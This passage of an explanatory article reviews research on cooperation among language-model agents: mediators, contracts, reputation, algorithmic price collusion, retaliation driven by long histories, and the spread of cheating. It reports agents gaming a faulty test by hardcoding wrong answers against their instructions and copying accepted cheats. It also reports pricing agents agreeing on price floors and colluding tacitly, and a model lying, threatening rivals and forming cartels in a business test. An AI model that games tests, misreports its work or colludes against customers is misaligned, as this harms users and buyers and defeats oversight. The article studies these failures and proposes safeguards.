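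A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose the two database agents agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 3 points. A lone defector then gets 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives 0 + 3 = 3, while defecting gives only 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does, and the same is true for any payment above 2 points.

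In the experiment, the models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one design and then voted for as many of the proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most votes went into effect, except that a contract applied only if every player then signed it.

| Arrangement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The same agents meet again, recognise each other and can see past actions |
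| Reputation | Agents have lasting identities, and future partners can read a reliable record |
| Mediator | Agents trust a third party that can act for them and knows who has delegated |
| Contract | Someone can establish what each agent did and collect payments |

Repetition and reputation give agents a reason to cooperate because the agents expect further rounds. Mediators and contracts can work in a single round, but somebody has to set them up before it begins. Although their agents have no time to confer, the haulage firm and the warehouse operator could agree beforehand to let the booking system schedule both updates, or sign a contract that penalises deploying without notice. Unlike the scheduler, the contract would also need a log that identifies who deployed.

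Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation among self-interested players in these dilemmas. They proved the same for repetition and the fuller reputation system when another round is likely enough. The results for mediators and contracts extend the logic of the folk theorem to settings without repetition. But universal defection is also an equilibrium in every case, so the proof does not show which outcome language models will reach.

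### What the models did

The table below gives the scores for each game, calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
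| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Repetition did about as well as mediators and contracts in the two games with two players and two choices, but much worse in the other two. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player, which may then stop contributing too. A contract can charge the free-rider alone, which may be why contracts did so much better in that game.

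The scores measure payoffs, which are an imperfect measure of cooperation. In the trust game, if an investor entrusts its money to a partner that keeps all the returns, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. Their average is 10, the same as if the partner had shared. The high scores in the trust game could therefore include some exploitation.

The most surprising result was that adding reputation information that should help agents recognise justified punishment lowered the scores. The models defected against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less often with partners that had cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Agents lacked a record only in the first round, so this difference may just mean that cooperation declined over time. If it instead reflects how models treat newcomers, an agent could gain by discarding its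 identity and starting again. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil the whole group's interactions.

Contracts had the highest average score, but the gains were not always shared fairly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen3 30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone does. The estimate for Sonnet 4.5 is very uncertain, but the researchers observed that it could be "overly nice" under contracts.

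The ranking changed in a separate stag hunt experiment. The best joint outcome gave each player 5 points, and the models averaged 3.67 in single rounds. The simpler reputation system raised this average to 4.96 and repetition raised it to 4.79, but contracts raised it only to 4.33. Players in a stag hunt need reassurance that their partners will cooperate, which a record of past cooperation can provide. Contracts were complicated for weaker models to reason about. Only GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B still had trouble with the stag hunt under contracts.

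Each combination of models, game and arrangement ran only three times, so small differences between individual scores mean little. The averages are more reliable because they draw on more than 50,000 decisions.

### When users switch to the models that earn most

The average scores describe a population with equal numbers of every model. In practice, users may move to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology:

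1. Every model starts with an equal share of the population.
2. The simulation calculates each model's average payoff against the current mix, using the results of the games already played.
3. Models that earn more than average gain share, and the others lose it.
4. The simulation repeats the last two steps 1,000 times.

| Arrangement | Score with equal shares | Score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
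| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single rounds, the simulation removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and most of the little cooperation there was. Under the other three arrangements, it led to almost full cooperation. A model that exploits others can do well at first, but its payoff falls as the models it exploits become rarer. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3 30B went from second most successful to second least successful. The simulation did not cover the reputation systems, where agents change partners every round and no pair of models has a fixed payoff.

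The simulation changes only how common each of the six models is. The models don't learn, and no new ones are added. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the most successful of these models cooperate with one another under these rules. A developer could still train a new model to exploit them.

### Telling models about a mediator or a contract

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve one-shot results, but by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. They tested five additions on six models. Without them, the models succeeded in 62% of scenarios, and each addition raised the average success rate. Telling the model that a respected mediator had privately recommended a particular action helped most, raising success by 31 percentage points. Announcing that the other party had signed a binding contract raised it by only 3.

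Unlike a mediator that acts for the agents, this one only advises them to take the action that leads to the best joint outcome, so the prompt in effect supplies the answer. In a coordination game, such advice can help even selfish agents, as a shared signal does in a correlated equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent would ignore it, because defecting still gives it a higher payoff. Tewolde and colleagues left out mediators that only make recommendations for this reason. The 31-point gain therefore shows how readily models follow trusted advice, which an agent with strict orders to maximize its own payoff might ignore.

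In chicken, two of the additions increased how often both parties refused to yield, which was 6% of scenarios without any addition. The rate rose to 26% when the prompt contained a message that the other party intended to yield, and to 38% when it described a binding contract that committed the other party to yielding.

The models were responding sensibly to what they read, since an agent that is sure the other will yield does best by holding firm. But both agents received the same assurance about each other, and if both acted on it, they crashed. Chicken makes up about a quarter of the scenarios, so the extra crashes under contracts could have lowered overall success by about 8 points. This helps explain why contracts improved results so little.

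An enforceable contract could not have failed in this way, because at least one party would have had to yield. Each party read in its prompt that the other had committed itself, but not that it had any obligation of its own. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about enforcement. It shows the danger of giving two agents separate assurances that each can exploit, which could also happen if two companies' systems each describe the other as the one that will yield.

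### Whether models respond to the length of the future

If models cooperate in repeated games because they expect to meet again, they should cooperate less when another round is unlikely. Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability δ in the prisoner's dilemma. With repetition, the scores showed no clear trend: 0.86 at δ = 0.7, 0.77 at δ = 0.8 and 0.84 at δ = 0.9. This doesn't show that the models ignored the future, because all three values are above the grim threshold and cooperation was always a possible equilibrium. The experiment would need a δ below the threshold to show whether cooperation collapses there.

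The simpler reputation system's score rose from 0.32 to 0.54 when δ fell from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the shorter future gives an agent less reason to protect its reputation. The researchers call this result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested a value on the other side of the threshold. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the database example, so the threshold is again 0.5. They ran tournaments among two language models and ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat, grim and a program that moves at random. Each tournament had five phases and began with two copies of every player. Players that scored well gained copies for the next phase. Before each move, the models received the probability that the match would end and the history of play with their current opponent.

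| Chance that the match ends after a round | δ | Moves on which Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Moves on which GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as theory predicts, with almost no cooperation below the threshold. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before. In the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. By the fifth, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that begins by defecting held the other eight. Competition between strategies favoured defectors in these short matches, whereas it had favoured cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, where δ was 0.8.

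The models also explained each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a sample of these explanations. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini referred to how soon the match might end in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of the match ending and cooperated anyway, because this "could foster trust". Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning drives their decisions. Gemini's sharp change in behaviour fits this conclusion, but an explanation that agrees with a move does not prove that it caused the move.

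Each tournament ran only once, and the opponents changed as some strategies died out. The shortest matches lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves in them were opening moves. GPT-4o mini never defected first, and it rarely had time to retaliate. Its 96% therefore shows that it opened by cooperating, but is little evidence of how it would have treated a persistent defector.

Newer models have since replaced those in all three studies, and models differ too much for the older results to reliably predict how the newer ones behave. Providers had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. Sinishaw and colleagues tested more recent models, but only in single rounds.

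A better test for a newer model would keep δ the same and change the payoffs. At δ = 0.6, grim strategies can sustain cooperation if a lone defector gets 5, but not if it gets 9, because the larger payoff raises the minimum δ to 0.75. A model that weighs its future losses should play the two versions differently, while one that has merely learned to cooperate in repeated games would play them alike. The payoffs should also be unfamiliar, because the usual ones appear so often in writing about the prisoner's dilemma that a model may reproduce the standard advice.

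## When repetition and contact make outcomes worse

The conditions that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. Two agents that expect to interact again and can see each other's moves can cooperate to keep prices high, just as they can to keep a shared database fast. A record of past rounds lets agents keep retaliating for old offenses as well as reward good conduct, and agents that can read one another's work can copy its faults. Agents that act once, unseen and without communicating can do hardly any of this, so their situation is arguably safer.

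### How repeated competition can keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost 1 per unit, and an agent at each shop sets its price every day. The number of units each shop sells is 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 4. Each shop then sells 6 units and earns 6 × 3 = 18. If both charged 5.5, each would sell 4.5 units and earn 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. But a shop that cut its price to 4 while its rival stayed at 5.5 would earn 22.5, and the rival would earn only 13.5.

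With just these two prices to choose from, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means overcharging. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model repeated pricing of this kind. Both sellers use the grim strategy to enforce an agreed price, with the competitive price as the punishment. The agreement holds if δ is at least

(profit from undercutting − profit at the agreed price) / (profit from undercutting − competitive profit).

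| Agreed price | Profit if both keep to it | Profit from undercutting at 4 | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 19.25 | 19.5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 20 | 21 | 0.33 |
| 5.5 | 20.25 | 22.5 | 0.5 |

Sellers that care too little about the future to sustain a price of 5.5 may still sustain one of 4.5. Poor monitoring protects customers because it makes collusion harder, as it does other forms of cooperation. If each shop notices only half of its rival's price cuts, the lowest δ that sustains a price of 5.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

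Economists call this tacit collusion because the sellers never need to exchange a message. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple learning programs could reach prices above the competitive level without communicating, though the stability of these prices depended on timing and on what the programs could observe. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with a single local rival. Their margins rose once both competitors used pricing software, but not when only one did.

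### Pricing agents built on language models

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a repeated pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When every direct channel was removed, the agents still colluded by reading one another's prices on a public listings board and matching them to the penny.

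The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers of the same product also end up charging the same price. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the prices were, or what happened when an agent undercut the others.

Keppo and colleagues measured prices in an experiment where sellers running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could not send messages. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and used the prompt to set how much weight each seller should give to future profits.

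| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that ignore the future | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one that ignores the future | 10% |
| Two, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Sellers that ignored the future treated each round as the only one and charged customers the competitive price. This is the best evidence in favour of one-shot interaction, because sellers that take future rounds into account can cooperate to charge customers more.

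Having more sellers does not reliably protect customers from collusion. The results for four and five sellers suggest that collusion breaks down in larger groups, but Anthropic's agents, which ran on more capable models, colluded in groups of up to eight. Differences between sellers do not reliably prevent it either. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a version less than half its size, prices still rose by 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

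### High prices without punishment

In the theory, sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish undercutting. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether language models punish it. They copied a market in mid-game, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original. Even a seller that cares only about current profit will lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a rival's cut, so they counted only larger responses as punishment.

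Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Most of the others seemed to follow rules of thumb that took little account of the market. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should not affect how competitive prices are, but most of the models they tested this way became either more competitive or less so. Several models also wrote about price wars but never carried them out.

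Tran and Yu then trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival, one that copied the model's last price and one that kept undercutting it. In their main comparison, each version of the model charged twice its cost when paired with a copy of itself, and each pair earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The version trained against the copying rival ignored price cuts, so a seller could have increased its profit by undercutting it. The version trained against the undercutting rival followed cuts in full, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

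Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers, whatever reasoning produces them. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding rivals' prices could end the coordination between the pair of agents that punishes undercutting. It would probably not affect the other pair, which charges twice its cost without either agent reacting to the other.

### How a long memory prolongs retaliation

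Collusion harms outsiders, but repetition can also hurt the agents themselves if they remember a conflict for too long. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds language models could see, from none to the last 80. Seven open-weight models played copies of themselves in the four social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues used. The agents were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and matches lasted up to 500 rounds.

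A longer history can do harm, even though an agent that sees 80 rounds can always ignore the first 78. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
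| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, traveller's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods game | 8.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Without any history, the models mostly defected, as theory predicts for agents that cannot respond to each other. A short history usually increased cooperation a great deal, but longer histories reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above 90% whenever the agents could see at least two rounds. Five visible rounds were enough to reduce GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 36.2%.

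Liu and colleagues think that agents keep retaliating because they can see the record of earlier conflict. Sooner or later one agent defects and its partner retaliates. This exchange soon disappears from view if an agent sees only the last two rounds, but an agent that sees 80 keeps rereading it, along with every retaliation that followed.

To check that the content of the history mattered, not just the prompt's length, they replaced the 78 oldest of 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 3.4% to 36.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts were as long as before, so length alone cannot explain the decline. But the invented record described a partner that had hardly ever defected, and trusting such a partner is reasonable. The test therefore shows that models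 respond strongly to the record's content, but not that they overreact to it.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence that long memories can do harm by pairing an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80, so that both took part in the same exchanges. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent with the short memory cooperated 32.3% of the time and the one with the long memory 4.2%.

Reasoning sometimes reduced cooperation. In the trust game with an 80-round history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it had to answer at once, but 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. In the public goods game, however, reasoning raised Gemma 3 12B's cooperation from 0% to 53.0%.

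What the model reasons about may matter more. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, taken only from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, this training raised its cooperation from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and also raised it in the other games. Almost all the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It played only copies of itself, so the experiment did not test whether other players could exploit it.

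These results make repetition look less beneficial. Tewolde and colleagues showed their models only the last three rounds, which is close to the length that worked best here. An agent deployed for months may keep a much longer record. Shortening the record also has a drawback, because a partner that forgets after two rounds can be cheated again in the third.

### How accepted cheating spreads

Agents can also learn bad conduct from each other when they have nothing to gain from cooperating or retaliating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass that test. Most of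 the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each member had submitted in the previous round. The record marked submissions that passed the tests as accepted and the rest as rejected. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

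The record may have given the agents permission, a method or both. Permission mattered, because in one experiment 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, but only 68% copied the same cheat when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. In another case, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejected cheats could still give agents a method, because they contained working code for a test that no honest solution can pass.

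Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone does not prove copying, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbours to cheat. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence of copying.

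Contact could also slow the spread of cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. But in another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat was unlabelled.

Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so most of the experiments measure how cheating spreads, not how often it starts. However, Anderson describes security incidents in 2026 in which agents also coordinated when their operators meant them to act independently.

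### Who bears the effects

Coordination is good in the database example and bad in the pricing example because its effects fall on different parties. The agents' payoffs don't explain the difference, since both examples are prisoner's dilemmas.

If both shops in the earlier example charge 5.5 instead of 4, together they earn 4.5 more per day. Their customers pay an extra 1.5 on each of the 9 units they still buy, 13.5 in all, and go without 3 units they would have bought at 4. Charging 5.5 is best for the shops, but customers lose far more than the shops gain. By contrast, when two agents limit their queries to a shared database, the firms using them both benefit and nobody else is worse off.

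The same test applies to failures of cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma, cooperation means that both sellers charge the highest price. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in this game fell from 42.0% with a history of two rounds to 2.7% with 80. Liu and colleagues count this as part of the memory curse, but customers of two such sellers could benefit from the lower prices. Anyone who measures cooperation between agents therefore also has to consider what they are cooperating to do.

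Sometimes the agents harm their own users. A team that copies an accepted cheat is well coordinated, and every member passes the test, but the user receives code that gives wrong answers. Similarly, the agents that used a contest to settle their fight over the backend left two of the three users worse off.

### What isolation prevents and what it does not

Isolating agents prevents some of this harm. Agents cannot negotiate price floors without a private channel or copy cheats from work they cannot read. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices rose 7% when one seller could not see the other's past prices, compared with 22% when it could. But complete isolation is often impractical. Anthropic's agents matched prices by reading public listings, which customers need to compare prices.

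Isolating agents also takes away their means of restoring cooperation. Messages helped them do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and may have helped end the fights over the backend. In Vaid's networks, an isolated agent would have seen neither the cheats nor the warnings. Closing a channel that could carry price agreements also blocks warnings.

Copies of a model can also make the same mistake separately, even when they are isolated. In Vaid's first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the opening round, before there was any work to copy. Agents had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence in their instructions. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Similarly, sellers that have each learned to charge twice their cost can overcharge customers without watching each other. Contact does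 not necessarily prevent shared mistakes either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that its agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

Using different models makes identical mistakes less likely and can disrupt collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices rose by only 2–8% when a language model competed with a simpler learning program. But mixing models can also disrupt useful coordination, as it did in Cobben and colleagues' one-shot scenarios. The case for using a different model is clearer when an AI system monitors other agents, because it doesn't need to coordinate with them. Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family.

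Training involves a similar trade-off. Cooperative training may make agents too deferential to a group, but Anderson warns that competitive training may encourage conflict and exploitation. His example is Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to be more resistant to hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in the test. These behaviours disappeared in a later model, for which Anthropic dropped both that training and some business-specific training.

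A more selective approach is to decide what agents may share according to who would be affected. The haulage firm and the warehouse operator could let their agents exchange update times through a log that both firms can read, since this would prevent a collision without harming anyone. Competing sellers' agents have no comparable need for a private channel. For teams that share work, Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and ensuring that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Agents could still build on one another's work, but a cheat that passed only the visible tests would no longer be marked as accepted.
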